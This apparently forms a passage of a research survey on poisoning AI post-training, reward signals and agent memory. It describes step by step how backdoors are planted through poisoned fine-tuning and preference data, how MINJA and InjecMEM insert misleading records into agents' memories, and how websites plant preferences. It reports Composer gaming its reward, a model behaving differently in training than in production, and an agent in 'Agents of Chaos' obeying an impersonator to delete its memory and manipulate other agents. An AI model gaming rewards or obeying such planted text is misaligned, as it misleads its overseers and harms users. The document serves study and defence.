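After a model has learned from general text, developers usually train it in several more stages, including supervised fine-tuning, where it learns to imitate example answers, and later preference tuning. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies attackers who poison both of these stages. These attackers have more power than a user with a thumbs-up button because they can alter entries in the datasets. They aim to create a backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests whenever the prompt contains a particular phrase.

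The following results are for Qwen3 1.7B, the smallest of four models, with DPO as the second stage.

| Refusal examples poisoned in fine-tuning | Preference pairs poisoned | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| None | 2% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

Clean preference tuning did not fully remove the effect of the backdoor from fine-tuning, though it seemed to. The backdoor then needed less poisoned preference data to work. Sanderson and colleagues treat the percentages of poisoned data in the two stages as a common budget, but the two percentages refer to different datasets. The 0.5% in fine-tuning applies to 4,500 examples of refusals, which is only about 22 examples.

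The results were different when the developer trained a reward model on the preference data and then used reinforcement learning. Poisoning either 5% of the preference pairs or the fine-tuning data alone had almost no effect. Poisoning both produced a working backdoor in the larger models, but not in Qwen3 1.7B. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) had already found that backdoors of this kind, which unlock harmful answers to any request, are harder to plant with common techniques than the kinds studied before.

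This is fairly good news about users who can only give ratings, at least where a developer puts a reward model between the ratings and the language model. Hillel and colleagues tested only methods without one. But poisoned ratings may complete an attack that began in another dataset, and a developer who tests each dataset separately could miss it. Strangers are unlikely to combine attacks this way by accident, because the combined attacks used the same phrase in both stages. When two attackers used different phrases with DPO, the phrase from the preference stage had a much larger effect.

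### Possible defences

Hillel and colleagues contacted major model providers about the attack and call for better screening of feedback, but they did not test any defence.

The simplest measure is to limit how many ratings each training run uses from one account. If an attack needs 200 ratings and the limit is 10, the attacker needs 20 accounts. That would stop many individuals but not an organised group.

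A developer could also drop ratings of answers that the prompt dictated. In the tests with invented animals and false news, the prompt contained the rated answer word for word, so software could find such cases easily. But this filter would also discard honest ratings, such as those from a novelist who asks which of two opening sentences is better. In the code test, the prompt specified only one detail of the answer, so the developer would need a broader rule, which would discard more honest ratings.

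Some manipulation requires no suspicious prompts. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) examines LMArena, where people compare answers from different models and their votes determine a public ranking. The experiment added up to 10,000 votes, about 10% of the dataset, all in the language where the favoured model did best against its rivals. The added votes were copies of existing ones, so each could have been an honest judgement. The bias came entirely from which questions people had voted on. These votes change a ranking rather than a model's weights, but a developer who trains on feedback from a self-selected group of users faces a similar problem.

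Human reviewers can catch false claims that automatic rules miss, but they can't read every rating. If 100 of 10,100 ratings are poisoned and reviewers check a random 1%, they have about a 63% chance of seeing at least one. They must then recognise it as poisoned, and a made-up market crash is easier to spot than one insecure setting in a working program. Grouping ratings by subject would help, because a hundred upvotes for the same odd claim are easier to notice when they appear together.

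*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) instead changes the training method, proposing versions of DPO that tolerate a limited number of reversed verdicts. This defense fits an attacker who tampers with an existing dataset. It seems to fit the user in *LLM Hypnosis* less well, because he writes new prompts, and on an obscure subject there may be no honest ratings that contradict his.

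## Cursor's coding agent: retraining every few hours on what users do

Hillel and colleagues tested their rating attack on a fixed set of ratings and trained the model once. Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI models, has trained its models on users' behaviour many times a week. It can observe whether people keep the code its models write, so it doesn't need thumbs-up buttons. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company uses these reactions to produce a new version of Composer, its coding agent, in about five hours.

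### Rewards from a keystroke

Cursor first used the method on Tab, a simpler system that predicts a programmer's next change. Tab runs whenever someone types a character or moves the cursor, and it handled over 400 million requests a day (Jain, 2025, *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*). When the model is confident enough, the editor shows its prediction, and the user can accept it by pressing the Tab key.

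Jain illustrates the reward with three numbers: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 if the model shows nothing. If the user would accept with probability p, showing the suggestion has an expected reward of

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns 0.15 on average, and one with a 10% chance loses 0.15. A model that maximises this reward makes a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance exceeds 25%. Cursor's actual formula is more complicated and accounts for the suggestion's size, among other things.

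Training then follows the policy gradient:

∇J(θ) = E[∇ log π(a|s, θ) · R(s, a)]

Here s is the state of the user's code, a is the model's action, π is the probability the model gave to that action, R is the reward and J is the average reward. Training makes rewarded actions more likely and penalised ones less likely. The formula holds only for actions taken by the current model, so Cursor needs users' reactions to the new version after every change to the weights. In September 2025, releasing a version and collecting these reactions took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher.

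### The five-hour loop

Composer can edit files, run commands and search the web. Cursor trains it mainly in simulated coding environments, but Jackson and colleagues say that a programmer is much harder to simulate than a computer. They therefore added a loop that uses real programmers:

1. The editor records how users respond to the current version. One cycle covers billions of tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes.
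2. Cursor's software converts the responses into rewards.
3. Training adjusts the model's weights to increase the reward.
4. Cursor runs the new version through its test suites to check that it hasn't become significantly worse.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version and starts collecting reactions to it.

The update rule F therefore changes θ, the weights, up to four or five times a day. The new version goes to people who use Auto, the setting in which Cursor chooses the model for them. An A/B test of Composer 1.5 gave these results:

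| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edit stays in the codebase | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

All three changes are improvements, but Jackson and colleagues don't report the number of users, the length of the test or the margin of error. The first two measures are also probably close to what the model was trained to maximise. OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o had the same weakness.

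In later announcements, Cursor emphasises other training methods. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in simulated sessions, with extra rewards for coding style and communication. For the next version, released in May 2026, Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks, according to *Introducing Composer 2.5*. It also inserted short hints at points where the model had gone wrong, then trained the model to behave the same way without them. Cursor doesn't mention real-time training in that announcement, so it is unclear whether the five-hour loop still runs. The Decoder reports that SpaceX has since acquired Anysphere, the company behind Cursor, and that Cursor is training a new model from scratch.

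### How Composer exploited its reward

Jackson and colleagues report two cases of reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing what the developer wanted to encourage.

The first involved tool calls, the commands with which Composer reads files or runs programs. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid call, so Composer learned to avoid the negative reward for failing by making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. The post doesn't explain how these calls spread. A plausible explanation is that the discarded examples left the weights unchanged, while the failures that Cursor kept made valid attempts at hard tasks less likely. Since probabilities add up to one, something else had to become more likely. Cursor solved the problem by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

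The second case was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so a bad edit could lower its reward but a question could not. Composer began to put off risky edits by asking the user for clarification. Programmers often want such questions, but the reward function had no point at which asking more of them stopped being advantageous. Without a correction, Composer would have edited less and less. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

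Tab also gets zero reward for doing nothing, which works well because a programmer who is typing hasn't asked for anything, so a missing suggestion does little harm. But someone who has asked Composer to repair a login page is still waiting for the repair after Composer asks a needless question.

Both failures came from mistakes in how Cursor converted users' reactions into rewards. The users had reacted normally, and no outsider caused either failure. Nobody chose to have the agent make broken tool calls or ask needless questions, so nobody controlled these changes under the test for de facto control.

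### Are real users harder to fool than a simulation?

Jackson and colleagues concede that training on live users gives a model more opportunities for reward hacking, since every step from data collection to reward calculation may have a flaw. But they think cheating is harder to get away with, because real users want working code and complain when they don't get it, while in a simulation a model that cheats just gets a higher score. They argue that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model.

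Some evidence supports the first half of this argument. In its synthetic tasks, Composer 2.5 had to rebuild features that Cursor had removed from a program. In one case, it found a leftover cache file and used it to work out a deleted function signature. In another, it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a missing interface. No user was there to object to these shortcuts, which Cursor found through automated monitoring.

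The weak point is the condition that the reward captures what users want. Users may well have disliked the broken tool calls, but Cursor was discarding those examples, so that dislike could not affect training. Cursor also says it found the needless questions through monitoring rather than complaints. Real users are a useful check only if the developer records their objections and interprets them correctly.

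Users also can't object to problems they don't notice. Composer normally gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. In that time a programmer will notice if the code doesn't run, but may not notice that it skips a security check. If they miss it, the edit stays in the codebase and counts as a success. Coding still suits this kind of training better than personal advice, where the GPT-4o update went wrong, because users can tell something is wrong when a program fails, while flattery gives them no such sign.

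#### What the tests before release could miss

The test suites include CursorBench, which Cursor builds from its own engineers' coding sessions. Its tasks require a median of 181 changed lines, compared with 7 to 10 in two well-known public benchmarks. Cursor also scores code quality and how the agent interacts with the user. A separate test covers ambiguous requests and might catch a model that asks too many questions.

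However, a behaviour that appears only with a certain database or programming library will go undetected unless one of the tasks uses it. Cursor's engineers presumably write little hospital software, for example, so the tasks may not cover it. A slow decline could also go undetected if Cursor compares each version only with the one before. A loss of 0.1 points per release would be too small to notice, but with a release every five hours, or about 33 a week, the model could lose over 3 points in a week.

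The model may also behave differently in a test than in real use. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, the Cursor researcher Federico Cassano says that the model can sometimes distinguish a simulated environment from a real one, and that it behaves differently in training than in production. He was explaining why simulations must be realistic, but the same problem would make test results less reliable.

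### How large a group must be

A single Cursor user supplies a tiny part of the billions of tokens in a cycle. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, studied how many people have to cooperate to steer a model that learns from everyone's data. Their main theorem concerns classifiers, which assign labels to inputs. One of their examples is a platform that labels freelancers' résumés with skills, and the theorem uses the following terms:

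- x is a person's data, such as a résumé, and y is its label. P₀ is the distribution of x and y before anyone organises.
- α is the fraction of people who join the collective.
- g is the change that members make to their data, such as adding a rare symbol. The signal set contains every résumé that this change can produce.
- y* is the label that the collective wants for résumés with the signal.
- ξ is an upper limit on how common the signal set is in P₀. A rare signal has a small ξ.
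- Δ measures how strongly ordinary data contradicts the collective. It is the largest amount by which another label's probability exceeds that of y* anywhere in the signal set.

In the strategy that Hardt and colleagues call signal planting, each member replaces (x, y) with (g(x), y*). The platform trains on the mixture P = αP* + (1 − α)P₀, where P* is the distribution of the members' changed data. Success is the probability that the trained classifier f gives the label y* to a randomly chosen person's résumé after that person adds the signal:

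Success(α) = Pr[f(g(x)) = y*]

If f is the best possible classifier for the mixture, then

Success(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α) / α) · Δ · ξ

The proof rests on a count of examples. For any given résumé, the best classifier chooses the label that is most common among identical résumés in the training data. The collective wins wherever its examples outweigh the lead that a rival label has among everyone else's. It can therefore lose only on résumés that are relatively common in ordinary data, and ξ limits how many of those carry the signal. Solving for α gives a collective size that is sufficient for a desired success rate s:

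α = Δξ / (1 − s + Δξ)

The full theorem also covers imperfect classifiers, and Hardt and colleagues corrected that part in a 2024 revision.

#### A worked example

Suppose a platform has 100,000 freelancers and 100 of their résumés already contain the symbol, so ξ = 0.001. Of people with such a résumé, 70% have the label "web developer" and 20% "database administrator". The collective wants the second label, so Δ = 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. For a success rate of 90%, it needs

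α = 0.0005 / (0.1 + 0.0005) ≈ 0.5%

or about 500 people. If 1,000 résumés already contained the symbol, it would need about 4,800.

These figures guarantee success, but a smaller group may also succeed. If the classifier used only the symbol, 51 members would be enough, because their résumés and the existing 20 would outnumber those of the 70 web developers. The theorem requires more people because résumés also differ in other ways, and ordinary résumés may be most common among the kinds that few members have.

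If nobody else uses the signal, ξ is 0 and the theorem guarantees success for a collective of any size. This fits the finding that one user could plant a claim about an invented animal, at least in multiple-choice tests. But real models don't learn perfectly from a single example, so the experiments are a better guide to the numbers.

#### The résumé experiment

Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on 29,783 résumés from a freelancing platform. They trained DistilBERT, a small language model, over 2,000 times to assign up to ten computing skills to each résumé. Some training résumés contained a rare formatting symbol. The researchers measured success by putting the symbol into every test résumé and counting how often the model assigned the target skill.

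When members could change both the text and the label, they reliably controlled the result with less than 0.5% of the data, or fewer than 125 résumés. Real freelancers often can't choose the label, so in a second strategy only people who already had the target label added the symbol. Getting the skill onto the model's list took about 10% of those people, or 1% to 5% of the whole dataset, depending on how common the skill was. This did not reliably make the skill the model's first choice.

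Models that had trained for longer were also easier to steer, which matters for a system like Cursor's. Replacing some of the other labels with random ones made the second strategy much more effective, because the ordinary data then conflicted less with the collective's data. The reactions of Cursor's users are also noisy, though noise in a real product isn't purely random.

#### Later work

*Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) adapts the theorem to limited datasets, where a collective must estimate other people's data from a sample. It confirms that planting a signal is harder when other labels are far more common on the same data. Several groups may try to steer one classifier at once. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) derives a separate guarantee for each group, and *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action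 with Multiple Collectives* (2026) does the same when data is limited.

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports an experiment with an industrial-scale music recommender. Each participant in a simulated collective added the same song to a playlist, and the trained model recommended that song more often. The recommender is a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, but it chooses songs from a catalogue, while an agent that writes programs has far more possible outputs. The classification theorem does not cover such an agent.

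### Why people might be entitled to steer a model

Hardt and colleagues regard such collectives as people legitimately pursuing their own interests, not as attackers. Freelancers who share data and coordinate are responding to platforms they depend on, whose algorithms affect their pay and hours and whose aims may conflict with their own. A collective could also help a vulnerable group, or get a classifier to ignore a sensitive characteristic. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* likewise presents the playlist strategy as a way for listeners to regain some control over what platforms predict.

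This argument is convincing when people change only what they are free to change, such as the music they listen to. It is weaker when they supply false labels. If web developers get the platform to list them as database administrators, employers may hire people who can't do the job, and real database administrators lose work. The mathematics is the same in both cases, so an AI developer can't tell from the size of an effect whether the people who caused it had a fair complaint.

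Even people with a good cause may not cooperate. Hardt and colleagues assume that joining costs c and that outsiders receive a fraction γ of the members' benefit. Joining is then worthwhile only if

Success(α) > c / (1 − γ)

With c = 0.2 and γ = 0.5, the collective has to reach a success rate above 40% before self-interested people will join. With γ = 0.9, the threshold is 200%, which is impossible to reach, so they will leave the work to others. Somebody who controls many accounts doesn't have this problem.

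### Which rewards can an attacker poison cheaply?

Cursor's agent learns from rewards, while a classifier learns from labels. Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, give an exact test for rewards in a class of problems called linear Markov decision processes. In each episode, the learner takes a series of actions, and each action brings a reward and affects which situation comes next. "Linear" means that the reward for action a in situation s has the form

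r(s, a) = φ(s, a) · θ

where φ is a list of known features and θ a list of weights for them (here the weights of the reward, not those of a language model). The next situation's probabilities are linear in the same features.

The attacker sees every reward and can change it before the learner receives it. He wants the learner to follow a target policy (a rule for choosing actions). Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues call the problem attackable if he can get the learner to follow that policy in almost every episode while his total change to the rewards, averaged over episodes, falls towards zero. This must work against any learner that would eventually do about as well as the best policy.

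To test whether a problem is attackable, one looks for alternative weights, within a fixed size, that leave the rewards for the target actions unchanged but make those actions better than all others by some margin. If the largest possible margin is positive, the problem is attackable. The attacker then alters rewards only when the learner departs from the target policy, which happens less and less often, so the attack requires less tampering over time. If no positive margin exists, the problem is intrinsically robust, and the total tampering needed for a successful attack grows in proportion to the number of episodes.

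For example, suppose a learner chooses once per episode between asking a question, which earns a reward of 0.3, and editing, which earns 0.6. The attacker wants it to ask the question.

- **Separate features.** Let φ be (1, 0) for asking and (0, 1) for editing. The attacker can lower the weight for editing to 0 without affecting the reward for asking. Asking then leads by 0.3, so the attack works.
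- **One shared feature.** Let φ be 0.5 for asking and 1 for editing, with a weight of 0.6. To keep the reward for asking at 0.3, the weight has to remain 0.6, so editing stays better and the cheap attack is impossible.

The second learner is protected because it treats asking and editing as related, so false information about one would also affect its estimate of the other. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also approximated more complex environments with linear ones, and the test distinguished the environments that were easy to poison from those that were hard. They caution that a result for the approximation may not hold in the original environment.

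### What this might mean for Cursor

Neither theory was written about Cursor, and what follows is inference. Jackson and colleagues report no attempt by users to steer Composer on purpose.

A group of Cursor users would have less power than either theory assumes. They can't write Composer's output or assign it a label. Like the attacker in *LLM Hypnosis*, they can only react to what the model produces. They also can't see or change other people's rewards. Jackson and colleagues describe the training signal as noisy and say that progress requires large batches, so a weak influence in one cycle may have no visible effect.

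Organised users, like a single user giving ratings, would have the best chance of steering the model on an obscure subject. Suppose a cycle covers 5 billion tokens and 100 organised users contribute 500,000 each. They supply 1% of the total, but if they all use a library that hardly anyone else uses, they may supply nearly all the reactions to code that uses it. They could keep every edit that calls their preferred function and complain about edits that call a different one. CursorBench might have no task that involves the library.

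Frequent retraining would also help them. If their reactions make the preferred function more common, the next version produces it more often and gives them more to approve of. They could see within hours whether their approach was working. Hardt and colleagues analysed a related case where a collective adapts its data after every training step. The distance between the model's weights and the collective's target then shrinks by at least a fixed proportion per step, as long as everyone else's data doesn't counteract this too strongly along the way. But that collective knows the current weights and can supply data that moves them in a chosen direction, which Cursor's users can't do.

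If such a group succeeded, it would be a de facto controller, and the change would affect everyone who received that version of Composer. Once the group stopped, other users' reactions could reverse the change if enough of them used the library.

Cursor is also considering versions of Composer for individual organisations. Twenty employees would find it easier to steer their company's version than the shared one, because they are a negligible share of all Cursor users but 10% of a company with 200 programmers. The effect would stay within the company.

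Other developers have built similar loops. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes how Meta trained a reward model to predict when users would give an answer a "Love" reaction, then used it to train Llama models. Positive feedback rose by up to 28%. The reward model sits between the reactions and the language model, and Sanderson and colleagues found this arrangement harder to poison in their experiments.

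Smaller operators can set up this kind of loop too. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a component that collects an agent's requests and responses, converts users' acceptances and rejections into rewards, and updates the agent's weights. A service with 50 users could run it, and each user would supply an average of 2% of the feedback.

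## Other users of a shared agent: records planted through ordinary queries

Cursor's users can influence one another only through training, which mixes each person's reactions with everyone else's. Shared memory lets one user affect another more directly. If an agent saves finished tasks in one memory bank for all its users, a record from one person's session can affect the agent's answer to the next person within minutes, without changing the model's weights.

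*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues), presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2025, shows how an ordinary user can exploit this with an attack called MINJA. The attacker can ask the agent questions and read its answers, but can't edit the memory bank or other people's questions. The figures below come from the paper's February 2026 revision.

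### How one session becomes another user's example

The agents in the study store each task as a pair (q, R), where q is a user's question and R the reasoning the agent wrote in response. When a new question arrives, the software finds the k stored questions that resemble it most and gives the model

(q₁, R₁), (q₂, R₂), …, (qₖ, Rₖ), q

The model tends to imitate the examples, so it reasons about q as it did about the earlier questions. If one nurse's question led the agent to the database table that holds blood results, that example can help it answer the next nurse's question. But the attacker's sessions also become examples.

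Shared memory is also used outside the laboratory. According to *MemPoison* (2026), workplace assistants on platforms such as Slack increasingly save facts from a team's messages in one store, so any member, or anyone who has taken over a member's account, can influence the answers colleagues get.

Suppose a hospital's staff share an agent, and an attacker wants it to answer questions about patient A with patient B's data. A doctor who asks for A's prescriptions would see B's and might give A the wrong drug. The attacker can't write a record into the agent's memory himself, and the agent has no reason to look up B when someone asks about A. He therefore asks a question about A and includes a false explanation of why the agent should look under B. The agent starts its reasoning by linking A to B, which Dong and colleagues call a bridging step, and then fetches B's data. The software stores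 the whole exchange.

This first record isn't much use to the attacker because its question contains the false explanation. The question doesn't closely resemble what a doctor would ask, and anyone who read it might become suspicious. So he repeats the process with shorter and shorter explanations. The software retrieves his earlier records as examples, and the agent learns from them to supply the link itself. Eventually he can ask an ordinary question about A and still get B's data.

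The record of that last exchange contains only an ordinary question and the agent's own reasoning, so there is no foreign instruction for a filter to find. To spot the problem, an auditor would have to know that A's data isn't stored under B.

Some agents, including the shopping agent in the study, store a task only if the user was satisfied with the result. This offers little protection, because attackers judge the results of their own sessions.

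He meets all three conditions for de facto control. He controls only answers about A, but for everyone who asks about A.

### What MINJA achieved

Dong and colleagues attacked three agents. EHRAgent answers questions about medical records by writing and running database code. RAP shops in Webshop, a simulated store with 1.18 million real products from Amazon. The researchers built the third agent themselves, and it answers multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

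Each setting had nine experiments, each with a different pair of terms, such as two patients, two drugs or two products. The attacker used 15 questions per pair, shuffled among 50 questions from ordinary users about other subjects. For MMLU, the attacker used 10 questions per pair, shuffled among 30.

| Agent and model | Data | Injection success | Attack success | Change on unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
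| EHRAgent, GPT-4 | MIMIC-III (patients) | 95.6% | 57.0% | −0.7 points |
| EHRAgent, GPT-4 | eICU (drugs) | 98.5% | 90.0% | 0.0 |
| RAP, GPT-4 | Webshop | 96.3% | 77.4% | −1.5 |
| RAP, GPT-4o | Webshop | 99.3% | 98.9% | −0.7 |
| Question answering, GPT-4 | MMLU | 100% | 68.9% | −10.0 |
| Question answering, GPT-4o | MMLU | 100% | 68.9% | −10.0 |

Injection success, the share of the attacker's questions for which the agent wrote the misleading reasoning, averaged 98.2%. Attack success, the share of later questions about the first term of the pair that produced the same kind of reasoning, averaged 76.8%. In the medical and shopping settings, an operator who checked only the agent's performance on unrelated questions would have noticed almost nothing.

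The ten-point loss on MMLU probably arose because planted records replaced useful examples. The agent retrieved five records per question, of which only about 3.2 were honest, and its performance improved when it retrieved more. The paper reports identical losses for GPT-4 and GPT-4o in all nine pairs. This could be chance, since each pair had only ten test questions, or an error in the table.

The attacker also had to send many requests. For pairs of patients, Dong and colleagues shortened the false explanation four times. If the attacker sent all five versions of each of the 15 questions, that made about 75 requests, compared with 50 from all the ordinary users together. In a busy hospital, one person's share of the requests would be much smaller.

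### When the bank already holds honest records

Dong and colleagues varied the number of ordinary questions for three pairs per dataset. As that number rose from 25 to 100, attack success fell from 68.9% to 31.1% for patient records, from 95.6% to 88.9% for drugs, and hardly at all for shopping. They suggest that questions about patients are short and similarly worded, so genuine records about other patients can displace the planted ones.

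Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) found a much steeper fall in their replication, *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*. They attacked a medical-records agent with two planted requests, then repeated the attack with six legitimate records already in the agent's memory bank, two of them about the patient in question.

| Model | Attack success, empty bank | With six legitimate records |
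|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 62% | 6.67% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.94% | 0% |

Sending four planted requests instead of two did not significantly change the success rate, but retrieving ten records instead of three raised it to 38% for GPT-4o-mini and 27.27% for Llama. However, the bank held six legitimate records and four planted ones at that point, so the agent was retrieving every record.

Sunil and colleagues conclude that the attack would be very hard in a real hospital, whose system may hold millions of records. Their evidence for this is thin. They used a single pair of patients, and although they describe 50 versions of the attack, a rate of 6.67% can't be a simple count out of 50 (one success in 15 would give that rate). Their planted questions also still named patient B, which an honest question about A doesn't do. This difference matters because their software ranked records by how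 many characters differed between two questions, and MINJA's final stage removes it.

The agent reads only the few records closest to the doctor's question, so the number of close matches also matters more than the total number of records. A patient with years of genuine records should therefore be better protected than one admitted this morning. Hillel and colleagues' rating attack similarly worked best on subjects that few other people asked about.

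#### Screening questions and records

Dong and colleagues tried using GPT-4o to screen incoming questions. With a prompt tailored to the medical attack, it caught 261 of 270 malicious questions about patients and drugs, but none of those sent to the shopping and question-answering agents. With a general prompt, it caught 244 of the 270 medical questions, 53 of 135 in shopping and 29 of 90 in question answering. With the general prompt it also flagged 34 of 50 legitimate questions about patients, which would make the agent nearly useless to a hospital.

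Sunil and colleagues instead had a model help score each record's trustworthiness before storage. With GPT-4o-mini, the system rejected all 23 candidates, including honest ones, which kept out planted records but left the bank empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 records with a perfect score, and 54 of them were planted.

### Several harmless records, or a single request

Both kinds of screening examine one item at a time. *MemIncept*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, describes an attack that spreads its effect over several records. The attacker's software searches for a set of ordinary-looking questions that resemble what the victim will ask and together push the agent towards the attacker's outcome. The study reports that the attack succeeded about as often as openly malicious records did, and that people and automated filters had difficulty flagging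 the questions.

For example, if a shopping agent retrieves five past purchases of the same brand, each made for a sensible reason, it may recommend that brand to a sixth customer with different needs. A reviewer would find nothing wrong with any single record, so they would have to check what the five have in common and whether the same person was behind them.

*InjecMEM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduced the attacker's work to one request with two parts. The first part covers many aspects of a topic, such as health, so that the agent will retrieve the record for later questions on that topic. The second is a short string of text that makes the model produce an answer the attacker has chosen. The researchers found this string using the model's gradients, which show how a change to the input would affect the output. They optimised it for many surrounding texts and positions, because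 the attacker can't know what else the agent will retrieve.

An attack of this kind succeeds only if the agent retrieves the record and the string then works. On MemoryOS, a memory system with short-term, mid-term and long-term stores, the average result was

0.465 × 0.766 ≈ 0.356

The agent retrieved the record for 46.5% of questions on the topic, and the string worked in 76.6% of those cases, so the attack succeeded 35.6% of the time. On MemGPT, another memory system, it succeeded 18.1% of the time.

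Honest use also weakened this attack, though it didn't remove the planted record. The agent retrieved the record for 61.4% of first questions on the topic, but for only 35.4% of the first 50 questions, as other conversations about the topic accumulated.

Unlike MINJA, InjecMEM requires access to the model's weights. A string optimised for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters worked on a retrained copy of that model 75.6% of the time, but never on the 3-billion and 14-billion versions. Optimising on two sizes at once raised success on the 14-billion version to 64.2%. Companies that build on freely available models are therefore more exposed than those whose model an attacker can't download. The attack also suits systems that store conversations word for word. Tian and colleagues leave to future work systems that heavily rewrite conversations before storing them.

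### A live trial with twenty researchers

One person can affect how an agent treats another if the agent talks to both and remembers what they said, even if it has no formal bank of past tasks. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make such agents misbehave. Each agent had an owner but also answered other people by email and on Discord, a chat platform. The agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that keeps memories and operating instructions in files the agent can edit.

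One researcher, who didn't own the agent Ash, persuaded it to help write a "constitution" for running its Discord server. Ash saved a link to it in its memory file, but the researcher could still edit the document. He later added special days when agents were supposed to behave in certain ways, and a list of banned members. When he reminded Ash to check the document, it tried to manipulate other agents into shutting down. When asked to enforce the bans, it removed people from the server. It also shared the link with other agents without being asked.

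This attack would be hard to find by inspecting memory, because the stored link never changed. An owner who checked the link on the first day might have approved it. The researcher kept control for as long as Ash consulted the document, although he had to prompt Ash to do so.

Another researcher changed his display name to that of Ash's owner. In the channel where they had already been talking, Ash detected that the account had not changed. In a new private channel, Ash could not see that history and accepted him as its owner. It then deleted the files that held its memories, tool settings and character, and let him change its name and reassign administrative access. Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's permanent user ID in the agent's instructions, though this works only on platforms that have such IDs.

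A third researcher, whose name Ash had published without permission, used social pressure. He rejected each of Ash's apologies until Ash deleted all the researchers' names from its memory and agreed to leave the server, though it refused to delete the whole memory file. When the owner told Ash that the server was its own and that it should kick out anyone who wanted it gone, Ash agreed to stay. The owner could therefore still overrule the researcher, at least after he noticed.

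Many other attempts failed. One agent rejected more than 14 variations of fake system commands, and several people had tried to impersonate the owner before someone succeeded. The trial was designed to find weaknesses, so it doesn't measure how often they would occur. The agents also had unusually broad powers, including unrestricted command-line access to their computers. Still, the trial shows that outsiders can change what a working agent stores by talking to it, without MINJA's careful series of questions.

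### One memory for many users

These attacks are a reason to give each user a separate memory, but shared memory also improves agents' performance. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, compared agents that learned only from their own user with agents that also learned from others. Across four models, sharing raised the share of correct steps in web navigation by 2.35 to 4.10 percentage points. Average success on personal service tasks, such as ordering deliveries, rose by 1.25 to 2.46 points. In coding, the gain ranged from 0.16 to 2.91 points on a 100-point scale.

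These gains are modest, and they came from a system that pools procedures across users but keeps each person's preferences in that person's own memory. A shared procedure may include a step to check the user's seat preference, which the agent then looks up in that user's records. Average scores were lower when agents could also retrieve other people's preferences.

Pooling records can also expose users' private information. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments called MemLeak, in which agents disclosed one user's information to another because they retrieved from a common store. Dividing the store by user or checking who owned each record blocked leaks through the common store. Neither measure helps with a record that the operator wants everyone to use.

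Dong and colleagues object that an attacker could get around keeping each user's memory separate by taking over the victim's account. That is true, but the attacker would have to take over every victim's account, whereas with a shared memory bank they need only their own.

The selective design of Hu and colleagues might stop the attack on patient A, because its software is instructed to replace specific values with general descriptions before sharing an experience. It would be less likely to stop a bad procedure, such as "refund kettles without asking for a receipt" in the kitchen appliance shop, which contains no personal details to remove. None of the three benchmarks includes a hostile user, so they don't measure how often such a procedure would get through. Hu and colleagues also found that sharing helps most when an agent has little relevant experience of its own, but such an agent also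 has the fewest honest records to outweigh a planted one.

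## Companies planting recommendations in assistants' memories

Researchers carried out the attacks on shared memory in those experiments, but companies have also tried to plant favourable notes about themselves in the private memories of real users' assistants. On 10 February 2026, Microsoft reported that 31 companies had attempted this, and called the practice AI recommendation poisoning. It did not measure how often the attempts worked.

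### From a button to a stored preference

Some websites have a "Summarize with AI" button that links to the visitor's assistant with a request already filled in. This works because most major assistants accept a request as part of a web address. The visitor expects a request for a summary, but in the cases Microsoft describes, it also included an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to favour it in future conversations. If the assistant complied, the saved instruction could affect its advice weeks later, when the visitor had forgotten the button.

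Microsoft demonstrated this with a fictitious productivity website. The Decoder's *Some "Summarize with AI" buttons are secretly injecting ads* describes the screenshots, in which the assistant stored an entry under "Interests" naming the site as the user's preferred source of productivity advice. The user had not expressed this preference. The website had written it into a message that the user's click sent to the assistant.

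The text from one of these links arrives where the user normally types, so even a model that ignores every instruction on web pages could follow it. Microsoft classifies the technique as prompt injection, but the link deceives the user rather than the model, which correctly treats the request as the user's.

In *CiteMET Method Part 2* (2025), the marketer Yesilyurt describes a small test that involved publishing a page of instructions addressed to AI systems and asking ChatGPT to visit it. ChatGPT didn't carry out the instructions. A marketer can instead use a button to put such instructions in the visitor's own request.

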